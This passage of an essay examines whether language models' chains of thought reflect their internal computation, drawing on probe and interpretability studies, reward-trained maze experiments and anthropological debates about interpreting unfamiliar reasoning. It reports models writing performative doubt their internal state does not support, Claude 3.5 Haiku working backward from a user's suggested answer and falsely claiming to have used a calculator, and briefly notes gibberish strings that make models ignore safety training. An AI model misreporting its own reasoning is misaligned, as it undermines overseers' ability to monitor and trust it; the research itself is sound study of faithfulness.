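w · h + b

with a separate w and b for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit these numbers on questions for which they know what the model went on to answer, and then test the probe on new ones.

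In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether reasoning models keep deliberating in their text after their internal state already points to an answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Probes applied to one token at a time did little better than chance, so the researchers used probes that take a weighted average over all the tokens so far, with learned weights.

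At successive points in each chain, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They used the probe, they cut the chain off and made the model answer immediately, and they had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model has an answer available that its text has not yet revealed.

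They compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall of facts across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, and the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and generally improved together. The table gives the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose over the chain and how fast the text reader's did. A value near zero means the two rose at about the same rate.

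| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose text also lagged on the hard questions. The measure compares rates of improvement and ignores any constant lead, so even a score of 0.012 doesn't mean the text left nothing out. Capability also made a difference. In the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

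For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence as soon as the question ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. For a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's top prediction was at first an answer that would be right in Python 2. When the chain of thought reached the difference between the versions, the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

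Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of chain performative, a word that suggests a show for an audience, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A probe can succeed early because the model starts with a strong leaning that its chain rarely overturns, even if it hasn't settled on an answer. The forced answers strengthen the case for the label, since they show that the model could already act on that leaning. An experiment with DeepSeek-R1 strengthens it too. The researchers stopped the model once the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy, so most of the text on those questions was unnecessary for the answer. Unnecessary text can still be honest, because people also go back over their options when they are fairly sure. It becomes misleading when it expresses doubt that the model's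 internal state doesn't support.

The obvious places to look for false doubt are the steps where a chain backtracks, reconsiders or expresses a sudden realisation. *Reasoning Theater* reports in its abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in chains where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but its detailed results show a weaker association. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 had 2.0 such steps per hundred in chains where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5 per hundred in its other chains. The text tended to change after the probe's prediction in some conditions and before it in others. A "Wait" in the text is therefore some evidence of a change inside the model, but weak evidence in any single case.

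### Putting internal states into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Gurnee and colleagues took a more open-ended approach in a July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an internal state into words that the state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, explain how the lens works and apply it to chains of thought.

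Let h(ℓ, t) be the vector at layer ℓ and token position t, and let L be the last layer. For each layer, the lens uses a matrix

J(ℓ) = average over t of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), summed over t′ ≥ t

The researchers work out how a slight change to the vector at layer ℓ would change the last-layer vectors at that position and every later one. They average the result over a large sample of ordinary text to get J(ℓ). To interpret a new vector from layer ℓ, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and pass the product to the final stage of the model, which normally converts last-layer vectors into probabilities for the next token. The most probable tokens are the translation. They may include words that the model never writes, so the lens could help to detect an unfaithful chain of thought.

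Wang, He and colleagues built a detector, VERITAS, on this basis. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful chain, they compared the internal states layer by layer at five stages of each chain. They used the lens to turn the differences into words. On one data set, faithful chains were more strongly associated with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". They then used a simple classifier to judge new chains by their association with the selected words.

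Averaged over five data sets, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.749 using the internal states of a small Qwen3 model and 0.737 using those of Llama 3.1. Guessing would score 0.5. The best rival methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, and small language models that judged only the text averaged 0.575 and 0.502.

These figures are weaker evidence for looking inside the network than they seem, because most of the states did not come from the models that wrote the chains. Various models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the chains. The researchers then fed them to Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and recorded those two models' internal states as they processed the text. These states cannot contain the writing model's computation, so whatever the detector picks up must already be present in the question and the text, even if the small judges missed it. In the largest data set, a chain counted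 as faithful if it admitted relying on a planted hint, which a careful reader could see. The results show that a network's response to a text can be a useful guide to whether the text is faithful, but they are little evidence of how well the lens would work on the model that produced the answer.

### Is the reasoning in the internal states?

Barez and colleagues want explanations to go beyond the text. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, goes further and argues that reasoning takes place mainly in the model's internal states and that the text is only a partial interface to them.

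Wang compares this hypothesis with two others. If answers depend mainly on what the text says, editing the meaning of a step should affect them more than any other intervention. If the gains come from extra computation alone, other ways of adding it, such as meaningless extra tokens, should bring the same gains. If the reasoning is in the internal states, they should often contain an answer before the text reaches it, and changing them should change the reasoning even when the text is unfaithful or missing.

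There is some evidence for each view. In systems that force the answer to come from a written plan or a symbolic solver, the visible steps clearly matter. On some tasks, replacing the chain with meaningless tokens preserves much of its benefit. But researchers can use probes to predict whether an answer will be right before the chain has stated it. They have also raised accuracy by adjusting a few internal features without asking for a chain of thought, and in larger models the gain was nearly as large as a chain would give. Wang thinks the last two findings shift the overall evidence in favor of internal computation, but calls this only a default working hypothesis. Wang admits that many of the experiments did not hold the amount of computation equal, and says the hypothesis could be overturned if edits to the text repeatedly had stronger effects than comparable changes to internal states.

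The thesis is partly true by construction, because the text can affect the answer only through the model's internal states. For example, if changing 42 to 52 in a chain on 17 × 6 alters the answer, it does so by altering those states in later runs. The limits on transformers count against the stronger claim that the content of the text matters little. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers provide, intermediate results have to pass through the tokens, so a full account of how the model solved it would have to include the text as one of the causes. The tokens could still carry different information from what a human reader takes them to mean.

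### How much the internal methods explain

Nobody can yet give a full account of that kind. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Even those graphs contain error terms, which stand for computation the researchers could not interpret, so it is risky to conclude anything from what a graph lacks. When the cosine problem came without a suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. Judging from the graph, it seemed to be guessing, but the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

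Length is a greater obstacle. A chain of several thousand tokens takes several thousand runs of the network, and each has its own graph. Anthropic estimates that understanding the graphs for a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and acknowledges that the method does not yet scale to the chains of modern models. If the effort grew only in proportion to length, a chain of 5,000 words would take hundreds of hours. Automation helps with narrower tasks. Wang, He and colleagues mention a 2026 project that computes a graph for each step of a chain and uses the graph's shape to detect errors. This can flag a suspicious step, but it is far from explaining how an early result in a long chain contributed to the final answer.

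These limits may shrink as the tools improve. They restrict what anyone can learn about a given chain today, but they don't show that its text explains the answer better than the computation does. A user who cannot trace the computation is like a doctor without a scanner, who has to rely on what the patient reports and on tests done from outside.

Even with better tools, people would still have to judge how to describe what they find. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk around inside it as if in a mill, and said that one would find only parts pushing against each other. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, applies the image to language models. A visitor would see activations and circuits, but not "a sentence-shaped reason waiting there to be transcribed". Researchers chose the labels "Texas" and "the sum is near 92" after looking at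 examples. Lindsey and colleagues call some of their labels very rough. One of their Texas features responds to texts about the state's law and government, which have nothing to do with finding its capital.

The researchers have good reason to think such labels are not arbitrary. They chose their labels and groupings before running the interventions, and a bad choice would have led to failed predictions. If the "California" features had represented something else, activating them probably wouldn't have made the model say "Sacramento". Correct predictions support a label but don't show that it is the only one that fits, and some philosophers doubt that any fact about a mechanism could settle which rule it follows. In practice, the choice of words can affect a result more directly. VERITAS picks its descriptions from a fixed list of 2,048 tokens, so a state that matches none of them is still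 described with the closest ones.

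## Reading unfamiliar reasoning as anthropologists have read other cultures

Anyone who grades or explains a chain of thought has to decide first what its words mean. A grader needs to know whether "if" means "only if", and a researcher who finds an active feature inside a model has to name it. The third position puts this interpretation first. It takes its method from anthropology, where scholars have argued for decades about how to understand reasoning that looks wrong to an outsider. Much of that argument concerns the Azande. In *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, Sharrock mentions a colleague's heartfelt protest against philosophers who "endlessly witter on" about them. The example has lasted because it centres on a short argument whose conclusion the Azande would not accept.

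### A collapsed granary and a clan of witches

E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist, lived among the Azande in the late 1920s, in what is now South Sudan. He found that they blamed witchcraft for almost any misfortune, even when they knew its physical cause. If an old granary fell on people sitting under it, Azande could explain that termites had eaten the supports and that the people had gone there to escape the heat. But they also wanted to know why it fell just when those people were under it. Evans-Pritchard observes in *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of his 1937 book on the Azande, that Europeans can only call this a coincidence, whereas Azande explained it by witchcraft. They compared the physical cause and witchcraft to two hunters who spear the same animal, and called witchcraft the second spear.

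Evans-Pritchard concluded that the Azande belief in witchcraft did not conflict with what Azande knew about cause and effect. He still judged the belief false, writing that witches, as Azande conceived of them, clearly could not exist.

The trouble started with inheritance. Azande believed that witches carry a substance in their bodies, that sons inherit it from their fathers and daughters from their mothers, and that a post-mortem can reveal it. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out what seems to follow, using a version by the philosopher Richard Jennings:

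1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit the substance.
3. A Zande clan is a group of people related through the male line.
4. A man, A, who belongs to clan C, is a witch.
5. Therefore every man in clan C is a witch.

As written, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Steps 2 and 4 imply that A's sons and grandsons are witches, but not that his brothers or cousins are. Including them requires another premise, that a man can get the substance only from his father. A's father must then have had it, and so must his father's father, back to the founder of the clan, who would have passed it down to every man in it. Evans-Pritchard evidently took this premise for granted, since he thought the conclusion obvious. The conclusion is merely surprising until a post-mortem on another man of the clan finds no substance, which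 contradicts it.

Evans-Pritchard reported that Azande "see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". In practice they treated only the close paternal kinsmen of a known witch as witches. He thought they did not perceive the contradiction as Europeans do because they had no theoretical interest in the subject and never had to confront the problem in daily life.

Later philosophers disagreed about what the refusal showed. When Evans-Pritchard pressed them, some Azande answered that the substance can be "cool" and inactive, or that only very close relatives inherit it. French reports that Merrilee Salmon and Timm Triplett considered this ordinary logic. They argued that if a conclusion is false, one of the premises must be false, and these Azande were choosing which to give up. Jennings objected that such replies came from individuals and were not part of established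 Zande thought. David Cooper had suggested in 1975 that Azande used a logic with a third truth value, "indeterminate", which they applied to the claim about inheritance because nobody could test it. Salmon answered that a claim can be hard to test directly and still be true or false.

So the same refusal could come from people who tolerate a contradiction, people who use a different logic, or people who use the familiar logic and reject a premise. The refusal alone doesn't show which, but other evidence about the Azande helps. They consulted their most important oracle by giving poison to a fowl and taking its survival or death as the answer. They then tested a second fowl, and accepted the verdict only if one bird died and the other survived. The Azande could therefore recognise a contradiction and act on it when it stopped them from reaching a decision, which is hard to reconcile with the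 idea that they lacked the concept.

### Whether the contradiction was theirs

The British philosopher Peter Winch thought that Evans-Pritchard had judged the Azande by the wrong standard. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), he argued that the Azande did not hold their beliefs about witchcraft as a theory of how the world works, so a European who presses these beliefs until they produce a contradiction has misunderstood them. Winch called this a category mistake, which means treating one kind of thing as another, such as faulting a prayer for lacking evidence. Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes his suggestion that Zande rites may express a recognition that life is subject to chance, "rather than an attempt to control" it.

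Winch accepted that beliefs must be checkable against some independent reality, and that any reasoning we can understand must meet some standard of consistency. But he held that only the way of life in which the reasoning takes place can determine what counts as consistent.

Winch was partly answering Alasdair MacIntyre, who had argued that we can't explain a society's behaviour without using our own norms of rationality. MacIntyre cited Aboriginal Australians who carried a stick or stone as the embodiment of their soul and, if they lost it, anointed themselves as they would anoint the dead. He considered the idea incoherent. Winch compared it to a lover who carries a lock of the beloved's hair and feels that losing it would be a betrayal. The comparison makes the practice much easier to understand, but it does less to show that the belief is coherent, because the lover doesn't normally think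 the hair is the beloved.

Evans-Pritchard's record contains some evidence against Winch. Azande avenged a death by using magic to kill the witch responsible. The dead witch's family would then blame a witch for that death and avenge it in turn, so one death counted both as a just punishment and as a murder. Families kept the names of their victims secret, so few people could tell that the same death had been counted both ways. The princes could, because they heard about every case. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura how he accepted both accounts of a death, French relates, the prince smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system. The prince readily saw the question as an objection, even though it came from a European.

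Lukes (1967), in *Some problems about rationality*, argues that some standards of reasoning are universal and others depend on context. Any society with a language must distinguish truth from falsity and must generally treat a statement as excluding its denial. Otherwise, outsiders could never learn the language and its speakers could not tell one another anything. What counts as a good reason for a belief, however, can depend on context. The Nuer, another people whom Evans-Pritchard studied, told him that twins are birds. He found that they associated both twins and birds with Spirit, and that the remark was quite sensible in their religious language. Lukes thinks interpreters need both kinds of standard. A society has to respect the universal ones in general, but particular beliefs may violate them. The Azande could therefore have been inconsistent about clans without being illogical people.

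French mentions a challenge from the sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor, who regard textbook logic as a set of learned conventions that has changed over time. French defends logics that allow some contradictions, and agrees that the laws of classical logic are not beyond question. Lukes's argument still holds if he means only that no community could accept every statement together with its denial. The logics French defends meet that condition because they are designed so that a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

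The philosopher Roy Sorensen reads the case differently, contrasting the Azande with Frege, who gave up deep commitments when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*. Sorensen thinks the Azande revised nothing because their problem was a sorites paradox. In the standard version, taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, so repeating the step should eventually leave a heap of a single grain. Each step looks right and the conclusion is absurd, yet people who hear the argument carry on talking about heaps. The argument about witches also moves by small steps, from father to son, until it reaches men whom no Zande would call witches. According to Sorensen, Evans-Pritchard missed the resemblance because he did not believe in witches while everyone around him did. Sorensen still regards the irrationality as real, but he thinks people everywhere share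 it.

A rough calculation shows how refusing such a conclusion can be sensible. Suppose that each link between a father and a son transmits witchcraft with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. A witch's brother is two links away, through their father, so the probability that inheritance held at both links is 0.95², or about 90%. For a clansman twenty links away, the probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This reasoning in effect replaces "always" in step 2 with "usually", as some of Evans-Pritchard's informants did when they limited inheritance to close relatives. Sorensen's comparison has a weak point, though, because a post-mortem was supposed to show whether a man had the substance, while no examination reveals the exact grain at which a heap stops being one.

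### White bears in the Far North

Alexander Luria's interviews in Central Asia raise a similar problem, because people there also declined to draw a conclusion. In the early 1930s, Luria led an expedition to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia to find out whether illiterate people reasoned differently from people with some schooling. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, during which the interviewers gradually introduced problems that resembled local riddles.

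In one of these, the interviewer explained that in the Far North, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there are. A villager in his thirties replied that he had seen a black bear and never any others. When the interviewer asked what the words implied, the villager said that only someone who had been there could answer. If an old man had seen a white bear and told people about it, they could believe him, but the villager had not seen one himself and could not say. A younger man who was listening volunteered that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears there were white.

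The villager would fail a logic test, but his reply contains a valid argument: only people who have seen the place can say what colour its bears are, he has not seen it, and therefore he can't say. So he could draw a conclusion from premises, but he would not use premises that rested on a stranger's word. His refusal is evidence about how he understood the question, and a tester who recorded only that he didn't answer "white" would have misread it.

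But the refusal doesn't show that schooling made no difference, because Luria's unschooled subjects also had trouble repeating such problems. *ISSA Proceedings 1998* (1998) gives examples from a problem in which they were told that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, then asked whether gold rusts. One subject repeated this as "Precious metals rust. Precious gold rusts", followed by two separate questions. These people seem to have heard the problem as a list of unconnected remarks. The psychologist Sylvia Scribner later suggested that schools teach the syllogism as a genre in which one answers only from the given sentences, so a person can reason well without knowing the genre.

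The setting may also have encouraged caution. Cole (1976), in the *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's study, notes that the campaign to collectivise farming was then well under way. Luria worried that strangers with odd questions would arouse suspicion, so he talked with people at length first. Even so, a farmer might have had good reason not to vouch for anything he had not seen.

### Charity, and how to find a mistake

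Interpreters who hesitate to call the villager illogical are applying what philosophers call the principle of charity. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist working out an unknown language only from what its speakers say and do. Quine thought that if the linguist's translation has the speakers asserting obvious contradictions, it is more likely that the translation is bad than that the speakers are that silly.

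Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, made the principle more general. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and an interpreter knows neither at first. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its second mast further back. If the companion had a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch. The interpreter can work this out only by assuming that the companion sees what is in front of him. Davidson concluded that charity is not optional, because an interpreter who did not assume that speakers are mostly right could not assign meanings to their words or identify their mistakes.

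Applying the principle without limit makes errors impossible to find. Lukes quotes the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who warned that charitable anthropologists may think they have discovered that no society holds absurd beliefs, when their method ruled out any other result. They would also overlook any social role that an absurd belief plays.

Text B, the faulty derivation of 17 × 6, shows how easily this can happen. It reads "10 × 6 = 50, 7 × 6 = 52, 50 + 52 = 102". An interpreter could say that the writer moved ten from the first product to the second, to get two numbers of similar size, and was using the equals sign loosely. The text would then contain no mistake. But this reading can be tested. If it is right, the same writer should produce 50 and 58 when given 18 × 6, and should answer 60 when asked for 10 × 6 alone. If the writer answers 50, "mistake" is the better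 description. An interpreter can therefore begin with charity and still find errors, as long as they test each charitable reading on new cases.

In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed an amendment to the principle of charity: interpreters should prefer to attribute an understandable mistake to a speaker rather than a truth the speaker could only have hit upon by accident. Suppose a guest at a party sees a man drinking water from a martini glass and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man he sees is not a philosopher, but a philosopher with a real martini is out of sight in the garden. Simple charity takes the guest to mean the man in the garden, since that makes the remark true. Grandy's rule gives the natural reading, that the guest means the man he can see and is wrong about him.

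To apply this rule, an interpreter has to know which mistakes come naturally to the speaker. People know this about one another because they have similar eyes and similar lives, but they have to learn it about language models by experiment. Someone familiar only with people would not expect a writer to give the cosine of 23423 as 0.8 because someone had suggested an answer of 4, but that seems to be an understandable mistake for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

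### Bringing the method to language models

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, apply this debate to language models. They ask how such impressive systems can behave in apparently irrational ways, and note that social scientists have long faced a similar puzzle with other cultures. They recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response. Roughly, a pragmatic interpreter chooses an explanation for what it helps people to do, and a pluralist accepts that different cases call for different kinds of explanation. Browning and Theunissen argue that these approaches also help determine when it is right to regard behaviour as irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

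Such a change of explanation is familiar in medicine. If a man says "good morning" to his neighbour at midnight, she will look for a reason, such as a joke or a long shift at work. If a stroke has damaged the language areas of his brain and his sentences come out jumbled, his doctor will explain the jumble by the damage rather than look for a point in it. The doctor still extends him some charity, because he may understand questions and answer by nodding.

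Similarly, if a model writes the same sentence two hundred times until it runs out of space, the repetition probably has a mechanical explanation, though someone could interpret it as emphasis. Each copy in the text makes another more likely. Haiku's cosine calculation is a less obvious case. "It worked backwards from the user's answer" sounds like a reason, and it correctly predicts that a different suggestion will change the chain. That is a good ground for describing the chain in those terms, but it doesn't show that Haiku wanted to please the user. Supporting that claim would take a further successful prediction.

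This approach leaves a good deal to judgement, because two interpreters with different purposes could explain the same chain differently. A pragmatist would have to accept both explanations if both were useful. But the approach does at least stop interpreters from deciding in advance that everything a model writes has a point, or that nothing does.

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, use a different part of anthropology, the study of how people use language in social life. They apply Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness to a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In this theory, a question calls for an answer, and a speaker who can't give one should soften the refusal. When Roose asked the chatbot for its internal code name, which was Sydney, it apologised and explained that the information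 was confidential. But Roose repeatedly ignored the chatbot's questions about himself, which was impolite by the same theory.

Jones and colleagues deliberately describe this exchange without referring to either party's inner states. But they infer from the chatbot's skill that language models have fairly robust internal representations of the social side of language, and they want researchers to study those representations. The transcript supports only part of this inference. The chatbot's replies followed the conventions of polite conversation, and something in the network must make that possible, but the transcript doesn't show how the network does it.

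A more cautious researcher could drop the claim about internals and treat chains of thought as data about how people explain things. Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 misdescribed its own computation but accurately reproduced the method that schools teach. A reader might therefore learn that method from the account, even though it is misleading about Haiku. Researchers could similarly ask whether models explain a diagnosis differently from a legal opinion, or whether the way they justify a sum varies with the language of the question.

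Even then, they would have to be careful about whose conventions they were studying. R1's conversational style, for example, reflects DeepSeek's choices and may be poor evidence of how any group of people explains things.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Anthropologists can often tell proper uses of an idea from misuses because the people they study correct one another. The Azande did not accept witchcraft as an excuse for lying, adultery or theft. When a man who had lied to Evans-Pritchard pleaded that he was bewitched, everybody present laughed. Their laughter was evidence that the Azande shared a standard that didn't come from Evans-Pritchard.

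A language model doesn't belong to a community of this kind. When one of R1-Zero's chains breaks off with "Wait", there are no other native speakers to ask whether it used the word properly. Training corrected the model's answers but not its steps. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to follow Winch and judge chains of thought by the standards of their own practice, because it isn't clear that they have any apart from success at the task.

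Users and developers do correct models, but largely by human standards, and Winch's essay gives a reason to think this is appropriate. He contrasted Zande magic, which was fundamental to Zande life, with the black mass, which makes sense only to people who know the Christian mass. Winch thought Europeans could call the black mass irrational in terms of Christianity, from which it takes its meaning, but could not judge Zande magic in this way. Chains of thought are more like the black mass, because models learned words such as "therefore" from human arguments. A reader who expects a statement after "therefore" to follow from what came before is not imposing a foreign rule. This argument would weaken if training on right answers gave familiar words new uses, as some strange passages in reasoning models' chains of thought might suggest.

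Anthropologists can also live with the people they write about. Evans-Pritchard argued with Azande about their explanations, and eventually found himself applying notions of witchcraft as spontaneously as they did. Fieldwork also helped explain an 1894 report that the Bororo of Brazil insisted they were red macaws. According to French, Christopher Crocker went back to the Bororo and found that only men said this, that women kept macaws as pets, and that the men depended on the women in important ways. Crocker took the remark as an ironic metaphor for the men's position. French notes that even this reading relied on a literal belief that men and macaws were both in touch with spirits.

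Nobody can share a model's daily life, and its explanation of what it meant may be no more reliable than Haiku's account of its addition. But researchers can restart a model from the same point thousands of times with one word changed, and examine its internal state as it continues. Evans-Pritchard could not repeat a question this way, because a man asked twice about the same granary would remember the first conversation.

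### What a step is for

Two of the anthropologist's habits still apply despite these differences, because neither depends on the model having a culture. Readers can describe a chain before they judge it, and they can ask what each step is for. Suppose a model has to say whether 91 is prime and writes: "91 looks prime. Wait, 7 × 13 = 91. So it is not prime." Read as a list of finished claims, the passage contradicts itself, as any chain that backtracks does. A reader who describes it first will see a guess, a check that refutes the guess, and a conclusion. The conclusion is the only step presented as following from an earlier one, and it does follow from the check.

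The description can be wrong, so it needs testing in the same way as the charitable reading of text B. If "Wait" marks a check, the model should sometimes change its answer after writing the word, and more often when the guess was wrong. If the model writes "Wait" just as often after right guesses and almost never changes its answer, the word may be a habit that serves no purpose in the argument, and a reader would have no reason to take it as a sign of care.

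Once we know what a step is for, we also know which of Lukes's two kinds of standard applies to it. Context can justify leaving out of a proof what its intended readers already know, but it can't justify a false calculation. If the model had written "7 × 13 = 93, so 91 is prime", a reader might work out that it was checking for factors and had multiplied wrongly. The calculation would still be false, because 7 × 13 is 91, and the inference would be invalid too, because ruling out one pair of factors doesn't show that 91 is prime.

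## The view that the text is not reasoning at all

Evans-Pritchard could assume that Azande meant something by their words, even when he could not make the words consistent. The fourth position is that this assumption may not hold for language models. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that writing a chain of thought helps a model reach right answers, but deny that the text has to mean anything to the people who read it. If they are right, a reader who wonders whether "Wait" shows the model checking its work may be looking for meaning in tokens that only make a right answer more likely.

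### Text as an addition to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of a chain as extra text that the model has learned to add to its own prompt. Let T be a task and A the added text. A is useful if

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

The idea doesn't require the added text, A, to be readable. Researchers have found strings of gibberish that, when added to a request, make a model ignore its safety training, so unreadable text can steer a model. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative. It also doesn't rule out ordinary reasoning, since the most useful addition to a hard problem might be a valid derivation.

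Their claim is also more modest than their title. They say that chains need not have a meaning that people can recover, not that they never do, and that any sense readers find may be an accident of training on human writing. They make an exception for tool calls, such as a request to a search engine, because another program has to act on them. They ask whether the question and the chain lead to the answer "in any logically interpretable sense", not whether models think like people. They want users to check solutions instead of trusting the chains that precede them, and developers to stop making those chains look human.

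Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating the word "aha", which DeepSeek's researchers had singled out in R1-Zero's chains, as a sign of insight. When a person says "aha", something in their mind has just changed. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, and that its next run differs from the last only by one more token. But before the model writes "aha", it computes vectors for all the text so far, and those vectors could already encode that an approach has failed. *Reasoning Theater* used probes and found a weak association between such words and internal changes. That weakness makes "aha" poor evidence of a sudden insight, even though the model has internal states that could change.

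### Whether the definition fits

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues from a survey of definitions of reasoning, most of which amount to thinking about something logically and systematically. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that gives the probability κ(y | x) that y comes next after any text x. Training fits this rule to patterns in a body of text, but does not require the rule to follow logic.

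Højer gives two tests for whether a model respects logic. First, if t rewrites x without changing its logical content, for instance by swapping two premises, the distributions κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should differ by no more than some small ε. Second, if y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", then κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Language models often fail the first test, because irrelevant changes to a puzzle can change their answers. Højer concludes that their apparent reasoning consists of statistical regularities, and proposes calling it "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from data.

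The tests are useful, but the description doesn't support the conclusion. A computer running a flawless theorem prover also has finite memory and picks each symbol according to what came before, so it is a Markov kernel too. The training objective doesn't settle the question either, because a system can learn more than its training requires. As the experiment on belief bias showed, people also fail in ways similar to the observed failures, so if sensitivity to content ruled out reasoning, it would rule out much human reasoning. The new word doesn't help much, since logicians also use "inference" for drawing a conclusion from premises.

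*Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) makes a related argument about base models, which have learned only to continue text. After "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," such a model would write "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. According to the paper, the model uses the same circuits here as when its conclusion is valid, so it is indifferent to validity. The paper avoids calling the result a fallacy, because a fallacy presupposes an attempt to get the logic right. This is a fair reason not to accuse the model of carelessness, but the conclusion about Ann is still invalid. The argument also applies less well to reasoning models, whose further training rewards right answers.

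### Mazes with the wrong working

The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt the text and check whether accuracy drops. What an experiment shows depends on which text they corrupt. Corrupting the training data tests what a model has to see to learn a task, while corrupting the worked examples in a prompt tests what a trained model needs before it writes its own steps. Only changing the model's own text while it is answering tests whether a particular answer depends on that text.

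Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, corrupted the training data. They chose mazes because R1's chains run to pages of ambiguous English, whereas a program can check every line of a search algorithm's log. Each maze is a grid of 30 × 30 cells, and the algorithm, called A*, gives each cell n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal, counted along rows and columns as if there were no walls. A* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. Its log lists each cell that it adds to its candidates or finishes with, along with both numbers.

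The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes with their search logs and solution paths. For other networks, they shuffled the logs, so each maze had the right path but the log of a search through a different maze. They trained others on mazes and paths alone. The table shows how often the networks found a legal path through new mazes.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct logs | Shuffled logs |
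|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Open caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The networks that learned from shuffled logs never wrote a valid log, yet they usually matched or beat those that learned from correct ones. In this setting, then, a log can help without describing the problem, presumably because the network does useful computation in its vectors while it writes irrelevant lines. But this doesn't show that the networks with correct logs ignored theirs, since two networks can solve the same problem in different ways.

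When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of shuffled logs approached 100%. They infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one.

Networks trained only on correct logs sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found the right path. This was rare on familiar mazes without loops, where 97.7% of right answers came with a valid log. In a separate test on mazes harder than any in training, the figure was 51.8%, and the network solved only 16.2% of the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues treat anything below 100% as a sign that validity does not reliably predict success. This standard is severe, because a single slip invalidates a log thousands of tokens long. Their breakdown of errors is more informative. In 8.2% of the loop-free network's responses, the log obeyed all the rules of A*, but the network gave a different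 path from the one the log had found. This happened with about one in six of the logs that obeyed the rules.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, much as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. For the network trained on correct logs of mazes with random walls, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the validity of its logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the loop-free network, validity on familiar mazes stayed around 97% or 98%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore reduce the validity of the text, but does not always do so.

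The length of a log was also a poor guide to difficulty outside familiar mazes, and a long chain may mean only that the problem is unfamiliar. On familiar mazes, the loop-free network wrote its longest logs where A* needed the most steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on mazes with random walls the correlation was 0.02. Given 100 grids with no maze, where the path is trivial, the network solved only five and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

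### Models that had already learned a language

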